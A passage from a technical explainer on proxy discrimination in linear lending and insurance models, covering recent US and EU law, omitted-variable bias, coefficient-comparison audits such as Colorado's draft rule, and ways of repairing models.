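Claimants usually have to find the better model. Fagan would keep this arrangement, as long as claimants can get the data they need for testing. Lenders understand their models better, but they have little incentive to search for evidence against themselves. A component search could make it easier to find a better model by showing which features to replace.

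### Lending law in December 2026

The CFPB deleted the business-need test when it amended Regulation B in April 2026. The new commentary allows neutral criteria unless they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of a protected characteristic. The postcode contribution in the invented lender's model came from an automatic fit to old ratings. If nobody intended it to act as a proxy for the group, the lender no longer has to justify it under this regulation.

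A component-level finding shows association and influence but not intention. It could still support a claim of disparate treatment, for example alongside emails in which staff discussed using postcode to avoid lending to group B. If a lender kept a component after an audit flagged it, the lender could not say it was unaware of the problem, but a court would have to decide whether keeping the component amounted to intention. The CFPB declined to specify what evidence would be enough, leaving this to the courts. Some lenders also asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance, but the CFPB did not add this to the rule.

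The CFPB bases the change on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The Fair Housing Act, by contrast, contains the phrase "otherwise make unavailable", which the Supreme Court has read as referring to an action's effects. The CFPB also worries that liability for disparate impact encourages lenders to consider race in order to even out their results. Opponents replied that intentional discrimination is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decisions.

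The courts may not accept the CFPB's interpretation, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. By the CFPB's own account, two federal appeals courts had found, with little analysis, that the Act covers disparate impact, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the lawsuit that Rouzer reports. It was the second over the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

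Mortgages are different because the Fair Housing Act also applies to them. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act covers disparate impact, so a mortgage lender may still have to justify a proxy that nobody intended. A component-level finding would be more useful in such a case, because the search can identify the features responsible for a difference in outcomes. As Datta and colleagues point out, the difference alone does not establish its cause, which matters for both the legal argument and any defence of business necessity.

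Federal agencies are now less likely to bring these cases. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. That leaves private claimants and the states, some of which have their own rules. New Jersey recently adopted one, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

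### Insurance rules and European law

Colorado and New York require insurers to show that their pricing systems do not discriminate against protected groups (Huang and Hooker, 2026, *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*). The regulators do not name the fairness criteria behind their tests, but Huang and Hooker identify two: proxy discrimination and conditional demographic parity. The tests check for proxy discrimination by measuring whether a rating factor's coefficient changes when the protected attribute is added to a regression. Conditional demographic parity requires equal premiums across groups for people with the same legitimate risk factors.

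In a test of conditional demographic parity, the list of legitimate factors works like a list of exempt variables. Huang and Hooker applied this test to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, allowing for risk and geography, and every insurer failed. Quotes in minority ZIP codes were $34 to $158 a year higher than in white ZIP codes with comparable risk. They present this as an illustration of their method because the data describe ZIP codes and the protected attributes are estimates.

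The choice of legitimate factors can change whether a model passes. In the earlier score X₁ − X₂, where both features contain Z, the two groups have the same average, so the model passes if no factors count as legitimate. If X₂ counts, the auditor compares people with the same X₂, among whom group B's average is two points higher, and the model fails. A component search would flag the model in both cases. It would show which factors the insurer needs to explain, but not whether the insurer had complied, since neither of the regulators' tests includes a component search.

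Under the European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination does not have to be intentional. It occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that the criterion is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The directive covers services available to the public, so if the invented lender operated in the EU and its two groups were ethnic groups, it would have to justify its use of postcode even if the proxy arose by accident.

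Direct discrimination has no such general defence. Weerts and colleagues propose two tests for it, proxy capacity and proxy use. A component with an association near 1 might meet both, which would leave a European lender with almost no defence. The postcode contribution, with an association of 0.36, would more probably be indirect discrimination, which the lender could try to justify.

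## Asking why a feature received its weight

Whether a proxy is justified often depends on why it helps the model. A feature may predict the outcome in its own right, as the genetic test for sickle-cell anaemia does, or only because it tracks the protected attribute. The component test cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only the finished formula, not the outcome the developer fitted it to.

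### Two outcomes, one model

In an invented example, a feature X equals Z + U, where Z is the protected attribute, U is unrelated to it, and both have a variance of 1. A developer uses least squares to predict an outcome, Y, from X alone. Consider two ways in which Y might arise:

- **Case A:** Y = Z + noise. Within each group, X has no relationship with Y.
- **Case B:** Y = 0.5X + noise. Among people with the same X, the group makes no difference.

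With one feature, the least-squares weight is Cov(X, Y) / Var(X). The covariance is 1 in both cases and the variance of X is 2, so the developer gets the model 0.5X either way. The association of 0.5X with Z is 0.5, and its influence is 1 because it is the whole score. The component test therefore gives the same result in both cases.

The developer's own data may not help. If the noise variance is 0.5 higher in case B than in case A, X and Y have the same variances and covariance in both cases. The auditor needs data on Z to tell the cases apart.

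### Refitting with the protected attribute

The auditor adds Z to the features, refits the model and compares the weights. In case A, the weight on X falls from 0.5 to 0, and the weight on Z is 1. In case B, the weight on X stays at 0.5, and the weight on Z is 0.

A short derivation shows what this coefficient comparison measures. Leaving out constants, write the fit that includes Z as

Y = b₁X₁ + … + bₙXₙ + cZ + e

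and the best linear prediction of Z from the features as

Z = d₁X₁ + … + dₙXₙ + R

where e and R are the parts that each fit leaves unexplained. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

Y = (b₁ + cd₁)X₁ + … + (bₙ + cdₙ)Xₙ + cR + e

Least squares ensures that neither R nor e correlates with any of the features. The brackets therefore contain the weights that the developer gets by leaving Z out:

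βᵢ = bᵢ + c × dᵢ

The last term, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias, is the part of a feature's weight that comes from standing in for Z. It is zero if the group adds nothing to the prediction (c = 0) or if the feature does not help to predict the group (dᵢ = 0). In the example, d is 0.5 in both cases, but c is 1 in case A and 0 in case B. If Y were instead 0.3X + 0.4Z + noise, the developer would again get 0.5X, but only 0.2 of that weight would come from Z.

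The invented lender's postcode is an example of case A. The loan officers added 5 points for group B and none for postcode, so b is 0 and c is 5. The covariance of postcode and group is 0.15 and the variance of postcode is 0.25, so d is 0.6. The formula gives 0 + 5 × 0.6 = 3, which is the weight the lender's model put on postcode.

Each d depends on all the features together. With the features Z + U and −U, for instance, the best prediction of Z gives each a d of 1, although −U is unrelated to Z. An auditor should therefore compare every weight, including those on features that look harmless. (A developer can also keep the weights from the longer fit and average over Z, which is a way of repairing a model.)

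### Useful because of the group

Some legal scholars think the term "proxy discrimination" should apply only to something like case A. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, treat it as a type of disparate impact. Under their definition, a neutral practice must disproportionately harm a protected group, and its usefulness to the organisation must come at least partly from that effect. Case B meets the first condition if a higher score is worse for people, but it doesn't meet the second.

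They imagine a life insurer whose algorithm charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which predict certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because people with a family history of these cancers are more likely to join. If the insurer could control for applicants' genes, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so it is a proxy for genetic information. Charging members more would also raise prices disproportionately for African Americans. But controlling for race would probably not change how well membership predicts claims, so on this definition the insurer is not using it as a proxy for race. An auditor who ran the component test with race as the protected attribute might still flag membership.

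This can happen without the developer intending it. Prince and Schwarcz argue that proxy discrimination by machine learning is almost inevitable when the law forbids using a trait whose predictive power the available data cannot otherwise capture. An insurer's algorithm without genetic test results or family histories would use data on shopping, television habits or location instead. The omitted-variable formula supports this for least squares. If c is not zero and the features predict Z at all, at least one weight must include some of the group's effect.

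They distinguish three reasons why a forbidden trait might be predictive:

- **Causal:** The trait itself produces the outcome. People with enough repeats in the gene for Huntington's disease essentially always develop it, so visits to a support group's website would predict illness through the gene.
- **Opaque:** The trait tracks a cause that nobody can measure well. Sex predicts car-insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men.
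- **Indirect:** The trait tracks a cause that somebody could measure but has left out. If a job requires height, an algorithm without height data might infer sex from applicants' Netflix viewing.

The coefficient comparison can show a shift in all three situations, so a shift does not show that group membership causes the outcome. The auditor can check for an indirect link by adding the missing measurement. Once height is in the model, neither sex nor viewing habits should keep much weight. Car insurers may be able to do the same for driving as they collect more data on sudden stops and similar behaviour. Several reasons often apply at once. Women's longer lives, for example, probably reflect biology, habits such as smoking that insurers can measure, and social factors that they can't.

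Critics of insurers' use of credit scores say the scores stand in for race or income. Prince and Schwarcz find this plausible, since people on low incomes may be more likely to claim for small losses, but they say much of the evidence suggests that the scores instead measure how careful people are. The scores would disadvantage poorer customers under either explanation, but only the first would make them a proxy for income.

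### How the definitions fit together

Tschantz arranges the competing definitions by the relationships they require. Four of these matter most here:

- **Capacity:** the feature reveals the protected attribute.
- **Use:** the feature affects the model's output.
- **Impact:** the output is associated with the protected attribute.
- **Capacity-induced use:** the model uses the feature because it reveals the attribute.

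Datta and colleagues' definition of proxy use, like the version for linear models, combines capacity and use. Kilbertus and colleagues' definition of proxy discrimination has the same two elements but gives both a causal meaning. They count a feature as a proxy only if the protected attribute may affect it, which excludes some good predictors. In Tschantz's example, an employer that wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Willingness and low costs both result from good health, and neither causes the other. Kilbertus and colleagues also excuse a proxy whose effects cancel out. If a feature P causes another feature to equal −P, a model that adds the two does not respond to P overall, although Datta and colleagues would still say that P has influence.

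The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's policy on which disparate-impact cases to bring adds impact to the criteria of capacity and use. Prince and Schwarcz's definition requires capacity-induced use, meaning that a feature's capacity must explain its use. Case B has capacity, use and impact, but it doesn't meet this definition because the model would use X even if X revealed nothing about the group.

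Tschantz derives a two-part test from their definition. If a feature is a proxy, it should be unrelated to the outcome among people with the same value of the protected attribute, while the attribute should still be related to the outcome among people with the same value of the feature. Case A passes both parts and case B fails both. Kraemer and colleagues give a quicker rule, that a proxy should be less closely associated with the outcome than the attribute is. Z's squared correlation with Y is twice X's in case A and half of X's in case B.

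One could also remove the feature's capacity, retrain the model and see whether it still uses the feature. Tschantz warns that there is no standard way to remove capacity, and the choice of method can decide the result. Replacing X with U reduces the weight to 0 in case A and leaves it at 0.5 in case B, as one would hope. But shuffling X at random among applicants also breaks its link with Z, which reduces the weight to 0 in both cases.

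### Colorado's draft rule

Colorado's insurance regulator proposed using the coefficient comparison to regulate life insurers. It released a draft rule on September 27, 2023, under a 2021 state law against unfair discrimination in insurance, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). Papers from 2026 still describe it as a draft.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources* sets out the procedure:

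1. Estimate each applicant's race from their name and address.
2. Test whether approval rates or premiums differ between white applicants and each other group, optionally controlling for policy type, face amount, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. If there is a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premiums, fit two further regressions. One contains all the insurer's variables, and the other adds estimated race.
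4. Compare the weights on the external variables, such as credit history, shopping habits and home ownership. If a weight differs at all, the variable counts as unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer has to fix the problem.

Traditional factors such as medical history and income are exempt from the last step, even if their weights shift.

The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) objected that adding any variable to a regression often changes the other weights, because the fit estimates them all jointly. It offered to help the regulator set a threshold. In case B, with 1,000 people and a noise variance of 1, the weight on X would typically move by about 0.02 by chance alone. Under a rule that allows no change, a feature would therefore fail even if its only connection to race were a correlation.

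The draft test has a more basic problem that a threshold would not fix. It compares regressions of the insurer's own decisions instead of the deaths or claims that the insurer is trying to predict. Suppose an insurer charges a premium of 0.5X in case A. Regressing the premium on X gives X a weight of 0.5. Adding Z leaves that weight at 0.5 and gives Z a weight of 0, because X already determines the premium. The draft test would therefore show no difference, even though X received all of its weight because it is a proxy for the group.

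This test can never find a shift when an insurer's formula is linear and the regression includes all its inputs. A shift appears only when the regression fails to match the formula, for example because an input is missing or has a curved effect. To learn why a feature received its weight, the auditor has to use the outcome the developer trained the model to predict. Huang and Hooker mention a precedent from 2007, when the Federal Trade Commission made the comparison with models of claims costs to investigate whether credit scores were proxies for race and neighbourhood income.

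### Quotes from 34 car insurers

Huang and Hooker applied the comparison to the Illinois car-insurance quotes described earlier. ProPublica had collected one quote from each of 34 insurers in each of 923 ZIP codes, all for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and a 2016 Toyota Camry. The suspected proxy was the state's figure for average losses per insured vehicle in each ZIP code. The protected attribute was whether at least half of a ZIP code's residents were not white, which was true of 104 ZIP codes.

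The researchers flagged an insurer if adding the minority indicator changed the weight on state risk by more than 10% and the change was statistically significant. With the usual formula for significance, they flagged nobody. With a corrected formula, the change was significant for all 34 insurers, and it exceeded 10% for 16 of them. (The paper gives the number as 17 in two places but names 16.)

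The correction matters because both regressions use the same quotes. A sample of ZIP codes that raises one weight usually raises the other too, so the difference between them varies much less than either weight does. The usual formula treats the two weights as independent and adds their variances. The correct formula also subtracts twice their covariance, which made the standard error 92% smaller on average. For Farmers Automobile, the weight changed by 22.2%, which was 1.07 standard errors under the usual formula and 12.59 under the correct one.

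These results are less informative about proxies than they may appear. By the omitted-variable formula, each change equals c × d, where c is the gap in log premiums between minority and white ZIP codes with the same state risk. Huang and Hooker had already measured this gap in their other test. The factor d is the same for every insurer because all 34 gave quotes for the same ZIP codes. The published figures imply a d of about 0.09, so each insurer's change is about 0.09 times its gap.

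The 10% rule then divides this change by the insurer's weight on state risk, which makes it easier to flag a company whose prices respond little to state risk. The test flagged USAA Casualty, which had a change of 11.5%, although its gap was one of the smallest, at about $35 a year more in minority ZIP codes. It did not flag Metropolitan Group, which had a gap of $120 but a change of 9.3%.

The test also can't show whether state risk predicts losses in its own right, because the outcome was the quoted price, not claims. The researchers lacked most of the insurers' real inputs, and their regressions of prices on risk, location in Chicago and the minority indicator explained only 44% of the variation on average. They acknowledge that rating factors they could not observe might explain part of the disparities.

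### Correlated features and guessed race

Even when the auditor uses the right outcome, the comparison is least precise when the proxy is strongest. In the fit that includes Z, the standard error of the weight on X is proportional to 1/√(1 − Asc(X, Z)). If the association is 0.95, the standard error is about 4.5 times as large as for an unrelated feature. The auditor should therefore report a confidence interval for the change in each weight.

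The training method can also make the result ambiguous, because ridge regression shares weight among correlated features. In an extreme example from Tschantz, two features are both identical to the outcome. If a ridge model contains one of them, adding the second roughly halves the first one's weight. This happens whichever feature is added second, so an auditor could conclude that either is a proxy for the other.

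In cases A and B, suppose the developer minimises the average squared error plus the sum of the squared weights:

| | Weight on X without Z | Weight on X with Z |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, least squares | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Case B, least squares | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Case A, ridge | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Case B, ridge | 0.33 | 0.30 |

With ridge regression, X keeps most of its weight in case A and loses a tenth of it in case B, where the group has no separate effect. The auditor should use ordinary least squares for the comparison, even if the developer used a penalty.

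Guessing race from names and addresses makes case A look more like case B. If the guess has a squared correlation of 0.6 with the true attribute and its errors are unrelated to X and Y, the weight on X in case A falls only to 0.29. X still stands in for the group because it contains information about the group that the guess lacks. Errors that vary by neighbourhood can also distort c, and therefore the estimated change in the weights. In Xin and colleagues' North Carolina data, the gap in monthly premiums between Black and white voters was $1.74 with self-reported race and $2.27 with guessed race, after controls for age, gender and neighbourhood conditions.

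### When the outcome is biased

The comparison takes the outcome as given. It detected the proxy use of postcode in the invented lender's model because the officers had penalised group B directly. Suppose they had instead added three points for every northern applicant, knowing that most of them belonged to group B. The old ratings would then equal 2X₁ + 3X₂. Including group in the fit would leave the weight on postcode at 3 and give group a weight of 0, so postcode would appear to predict the ratings independently of group.

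Yet this is redlining, which Prince and Schwarcz treat as the classic example of proxy discrimination. Postcode was useful to the officers because it let them penalise group B. Evidence of this would be in the officers' emails or instructions, not in the weights. Tschantz also considers such tests better suited to unintentional discrimination.

This can happen without anyone intending the bias. Heavy policing can make a neighbourhood predict recorded crime whether or not it predicts offending. If heavy policing has this effect among people of the same race, neighbourhood will keep its weight when the auditor adds race to the model.

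### When the features reproduce the attribute exactly

In the three-feature example, X₁ = Z + U and X₂ = Z − U, so Z is exactly half of X₁ + X₂. Suppose the score X₁ + 2X₂ + X₃ came from a least-squares fit. When the auditor adds Z, any amount of weight can move from X₁ and X₂ to Z without changing a single prediction. These are four of the infinitely many solutions, all with a weight of 1 on X₃:

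| Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Weight on Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | 4 |

The first row looks like case B for both features. In the third, X₁ seems to have received all its weight because it stands in for Z, and in the fourth, the same seems true of X₂. Huang and Hooker exclude this situation by assumption. Statistical software often drops one of the redundant columns, so the auditor's conclusion could depend on the column order in the file. If the features reproduce Z almost exactly, the software will return a single answer, but the standard errors may be too large for it to be useful.

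More data on the same features would not help, because no outcome could distinguish Z from half of X₁ + X₂. The component search avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on where the weights came from. It finds the perfect proxy 2Z in this score whichever row of the table is closest to the truth.

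## Removing proxy use from a linear model

An auditor who finds an unjustified proxy can ask the developer to drop a feature, remove only the part of the score that acts as the proxy, or retrain the model so that its features no longer act as a proxy for the group. All of these changes alter people's scores, and some leave a model that would fail the same test again.

### Four repairs of the same score

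In the three-feature example, X₁ = Z + U, X₂ = Z − U and X₃ = W, so the score X₁ + 2X₂ + X₃ equals 3Z − U + W. The table compares four ways to repair this score. "Share kept" is the squared correlation between the new scores and the original ones.

| Repair | New score | Share kept | Association of the output | Highest association of any component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X₁ + 2X₂ + X₃ | 100% | 0.36 | 1.00 |
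| Drop X₁ and refit | 1.4X₂ + X₃ | 87% | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Subtract the strongest proxy | X₂ + X₃ | 85% | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Remove Z from every feature | −U + W | 64% | 0 | 0 |
| Keep X₃ alone | X₃ | 48% | 0 | 0 |

For the first repair, the developer deletes X₁ and fits the other two features to the original score by least squares. For the second, the developer subtracts 2Z from the original score, which doesn't require knowing anyone's group membership because X₁ + X₂ = 2Z. This removes X₁ and half of the 2X₂ term, but the original score contained 3Z, so the remaining X₂ still contains Z.

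These two repairs keep most of the score, but neither passes at the recommended thresholds of 0.05, because the whole score's association is still 0.09 after one and 0.06 after the other. To pass while still using X₂, the developer would have to cut its weight to about 0.17, which would keep 57% of the score.

Removing Z from a feature means subtracting the feature's average for the person's group, which turns X₁ into U and X₂ into −U. A score uncorrelated with Z can keep at most 64% of the original score's variance, because Z accounts for the other 36%.

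The developer normally needs to know each applicant's group to make this adjustment. In the invented lender's town, 20% of group A and 80% of group B live in the north. After the adjustment, the postcode feature is 0.8 for a northern applicant from group A and 0.2 for one from group B. With a weight of 3, two neighbours with the same payment history would receive scores 1.8 points apart because they belong to different groups.

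The zeros in the table also depend on where the audit starts. If it starts from the raw data, the score is X₁ + 2X₂ + X₃ − 3Z, in which −3Z is a perfect proxy with an influence of 0.56. The repair works by cancellation, so the component test still flags the −3Z term.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus et al., 2017) proposes a causal repair that also works by cancellation, with weights chosen so that a proxy has no overall effect on the prediction. Suppose each one-point increase in a proxy P raises another feature, X, by half a point. If X has a weight of 1, giving P a weight of −0.5 cancels the effect of P through X. The model can still use the part of X that P does not cause. But the component test would flag −0.5P if P revealed the group and varied enough.

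A low share kept does not necessarily mean a less accurate score, since the original score may be biased. The lender's score reproduces the loan officers' old ratings, and it does so less closely without postcode. If the officers' surcharge had nothing to do with repayment, dropping postcode would not make the score worse at predicting who repays.

### Dropping a feature and retraining

The result of dropping a feature depends on which feature the developer drops. X₁ and X₂ each have an association of 0.20, so their individual associations are no basis for choosing between them. But if the developer drops X₂ instead of X₁, the refitted score is −0.2X₁ + X₃, which keeps only 49% of the original. The weight on X₁ becomes negative because X₁ has a slightly negative covariance with the original score.

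Removing one of two features that together form a proxy can also increase discrimination. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) describes a simulation with three features, each either −1 or 1, in which the outcome depends mainly on the product of the first two, which are both proxies for the group. When the researchers removed the first feature and retrained a logistic regression, their measure of discrimination rose from 14.0% to 24.8%. They then altered one group's data before it entered the model, which reduced the measure to 0.0% but requires knowing who belongs to the group.

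Retraining can also create new proxies. In their work on privacy, Datta and colleagues treated marital status as the protected attribute in the UCI Adult data. They removed the obvious proxy, relationship status, and trained a new decision tree, which combined age, sex and capital losses into another proxy for marital status.

*Big Data and Discrimination* uses a simulation based on real mortgage data to argue that restricting the inputs to a lender's model can have a limited effect on disparities and can even widen price gaps.

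### Replacing part of the model with a constant

Datta and colleagues repair a model without retraining it, so they don't need to know how the developer trained it. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Find every part of the program that reaches both thresholds, and keep those that the human experts reject.
2. Choose one of these parts. List the smaller calculations inside it. If the part is a question in a decision tree, also list the calculations in the branches below it.
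3. For each item on the list, including the whole part, find the constant that could replace it with the least loss of accuracy.
4. Discard replacements that leave the part above both thresholds. Of the rest, make the one that costs the least accuracy.
5. Test the new program, and repeat until no rejected proxy remains.

Replacing the part with a constant always works, because a constant carries no information about anyone's group. Each replacement also makes the program smaller, so the process must end.

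The same steps work for the three-feature score. Suppose the experts reject X₁ plus half of 2X₂, and the association threshold is 0.5. Replacing either term alone with its average would reduce the component's association to 0.20 and produce an average squared error of 5. Replacing both produces an error of only 4, because the U in one term cancels the U in the other. The algorithm therefore replaces both, which leaves X₂ + X₃. With both thresholds at 0.05, this score would fail the next test, and the algorithm would then replace X₂, leaving only X₃.

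Datta and colleagues tried the repair on their decision tree for the Adult data. The tree's first question, about relationship status, was a strong proxy for gender. The algorithm kept that question and replaced one about education in a branch below it. The relationship question then had much less influence, presumably because its two branches now led to the same answer more often. The whole tree's association with gender also fell, and most of the tree stayed the same.

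The researchers say that the ideal solution would have been to remove gender from the relationship feature by merging "husband" and "wife" into one category. They report no accuracy figure for the repaired tree. They generally expect repairs to reduce accuracy, although a simpler model sometimes does better on new data.

In another test, they inserted an artificial proxy for alcohol use into a tree that predicted students' grades. As the proxy's influence increased, agreement between the repaired and unrepaired trees fell roughly linearly, so removing a minor proxy changed few predictions.

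### Fitting with the attribute, then averaging it out

Dropping a feature also discards whatever it predicts in its own right. A developer can keep that part by using the protected attribute during training:

1. Fit the outcome to the features and Z together.
2. When scoring people, replace Z with its average, so that everyone receives the same amount for it.

For a linear model, the result is

Ŷ = b₁X₁ + … + bₙXₙ + c × (average of Z)

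Averaging removes the omitted-variable term, c × dᵢ, which each weight would include if the developer fitted the model without Z. The weight on X becomes 0 in case A, where X only tracks the group, and stays at 0.5 in case B, where X is useful in itself. For the invented lender, the method gives 2X₁ + 2.5, which leaves out postcode and removes the gap between the groups.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed this approach and illustrated it with data from a US programme for unemployed workers. The programme ranks people by how likely they are to use up their unemployment benefits and refers them to services that help them find work (Coffey Communications, *Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services Evaluation of State Worker Profiling Models*, 2007). Pope and Sydnor report that their method can eliminate proxy effects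 and predict more accurately than a model that excludes the contentious variables.

*Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) developed essentially the same method for insurers. In its made-up health-insurance portfolio, 85% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers are women, and women claim more often than men. The table shows claim rates and the two ways of pricing without using a customer's sex.

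| | Women's claim rate | Men's claim rate | Price that ignores sex | Price after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

The price that ignores sex is the average claim rate for each row, so the smokers' price reflects mostly women's claims. To average out sex, the insurer weights women's and men's rates in both rows by their shares of the whole portfolio, 45% and 55%. The surcharge for smoking then falls from 0.053 to 0.016, so about 70% of the original surcharge came from smokers being more likely to be women.

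These prices would bring in enough to cover only 110.8 of the portfolio's 112 claims. The insurer can correct this by raising the weight on women's rates to 48.3%. An additive linear model doesn't have this problem, because replacing Z with its average leaves the average score unchanged.

The same team examined a real motor-insurance portfolio. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) reports that, under standard pricing models, young members of one ethnic minority would pay more than if ethnicity had no direct or indirect effect on prices.

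In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) studied pretrial detention decisions in New York City. They proposed two algorithms that include race when estimating the model but, as Chicago Policy Review's *The Dubious Nature of “Race Blind” Predictive Algorithms in the Courtroom* explains, leave out the individual's race when making the decision. Both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with commonly used algorithms.

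### What averaging does not fix

Averaging doesn't remove a feature's association with the group. In case B, the model is 0.5X before and after the repair, and the component test flags it both times. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) states the general rule that if the protected attribute adds nothing once the other features are known, the averaged price equals the price that ignores the attribute.

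In a second paper, *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), Lindholm and colleagues defend this result. They imagine an insurer whose expected claims depend only on a feature X₁, which has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected attribute. They regard X₁ as the obvious fair price, but it violates demographic parity. To satisfy parity, the insurer would have to charge everyone the same price. A competitor whose customers showed no such correlation could still charge X₁, which Lindholm and colleagues consider an unreasonable distortion of the market. X₁ also fails equalized odds and another popular group criterion. Lindholm and colleagues call this puzzling and invite responses.

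Their argument assumes that a feature which genuinely predicts claims is a fair basis for prices. Someone who thinks insurers should share the cost of group differences would reject that assumption. At the recommended thresholds, the component test would pass this price because its association is only 0.01, but would flag a similar price with a correlation of 0.3.

Averaging can even widen the gap between groups. Suppose X = Z + U as in case B, but the outcome is 0.5X − 0.5Z + noise. A model without Z gives X a weight of 0.25, because the group with higher average X has lower outcomes than the other group at the same X. Averaging raises the weight to 0.5 and doubles the gap. Lindholm and colleagues make the same point about smoking. If women smoked less than men but claimed more, ignoring sex would understate the effect of smoking, and averaging would raise smokers' prices. They say their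 method is not meant to correct for historical or current injustice.

The method also needs data in which group membership and the features vary separately. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of an insurer that records whether customers attended a girls' college or a boys' college. No customer attended a college for the other sex, so the insurer cannot estimate from the data what such customers would cost. It has to drop the feature or make the untestable assumption that the difference in cost between women and men is the same whatever their education.

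The three-feature score has this problem because its features reproduce Z exactly. Each of the equally good sets of weights gives a different repaired model:

| Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Weight on Z | Score after averaging out Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 3Z − U + W |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Z − U + W |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | −U + W |

The first row leaves the score unchanged. The second is the same as subtracting the strongest proxy, and the third is the same as removing Z from every feature.

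Like the coefficient comparison, averaging treats the outcome as correct, so it cannot remove redlining already in the old ratings. Even if a cost model is fair, insurers can undo that fairness when they adjust prices to what customers are willing to pay, according to research cited by Huang and Hooker.

### When nobody has recorded the attribute

Lindholm and colleagues stress that averaging generally requires insurers to collect the protected attribute, which customers may regard as an invasion of privacy. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, propose a method for linear and logistic models when nobody has recorded it:

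1. Choose features that probably depend on the attribute, and fit a mixture model to them. This assumes that the data come from several hidden groups, each with its own typical values, and estimates the probability that each person belongs to each group.
2. Regress every feature on these probabilities and keep only what is left over.
3. Fit the outcome to the leftover parts. For a numerical outcome, the fit limits the share of the score's variance that the estimated groups can explain.

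Lin and Booth tested the method on simulations and on three benchmark datasets, including Adult and the COMPAS reoffending data. They report that it can substantially reduce group disparities with a modest loss of accuracy.

The method's main weakness is that the hidden groups its mixture model finds could reflect age or income instead of race. For numerical outcomes, Lin and Booth choose the candidate estimate that leads to the most accurate final predictions. This criterion could favour groups that have little to do with the protected attribute, since removing irrelevant information reduces accuracy only slightly.

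Removing even a good estimate of the protected attribute from a feature removes only part of the feature's association with that attribute. Suppose X = Z + U, where Z and U have equal variances, and the estimate has a squared correlation of 0.6 with Z and errors unrelated to U. Removing the estimate from X reduces its association with the true attribute from 0.50 to 0.11, which is still above the recommended threshold. An auditor who used the same estimate to test the repaired feature would measure an association of 0.

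### Correcting the outcome as well as the features

Repairing only the features may miss half of the cause. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* describes experiments in which researchers damaged the training data of five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images. They removed members of the disadvantaged group and changed some of that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. They also made proxies stronger by adding a feature equal to the protected attribute plus noise, or weaker by deleting the features that best predicted the attribute. They trained each model ten times and tested it on undamaged data.

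Removing members of the group led to less discrimination than people usually assume. Combinations of biased outcomes and proxies were much more harmful.

In a linear model, biased outcomes and proxies matter in combination because the omitted-variable term is a product, c × dᵢ. Biased outcomes give the group a separate effect, c, and dᵢ is nonzero when feature i is a proxy for the group. A developer who can correct the outcomes may therefore not need to remove every proxy. In the lender's case, removing the officers' five-point surcharge from the old ratings before training would reduce the weight on postcode to 0.

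### Using the attribute legally

Most of these methods use protected information somewhere, and the law may forbid that even when the purpose is to prevent discrimination. Yang and Dobbie describe a mainstream US legal view that using race in a predictive algorithm is problematic and potentially unconstitutional under the Equal Protection Clause, which applies to public bodies such as courts. They argue that their algorithms uphold the clause by preventing race from affecting predictions, either directly or through other features. *Race-Aware Algorithms* observes that building fair algorithms requires explicit attention to race, and that scholars have begun to question whether this is lawful.

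Removing Z from every feature is the riskiest of these repairs, because it gives different scores to people who differ only in their group. Regulation B prohibits this for race in US credit scores. Averaging gives the same score to everyone with the same features, but the developer still uses race to set the weights. A developer who drops a feature or subtracts a component needs Z only for the audit.

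Prince and Schwarcz suggest changing the law to make such repairs easier. Their options include requiring firms to collect and disclose data on protected groups, and requiring them to use models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables.

### Checks to repeat after a repair

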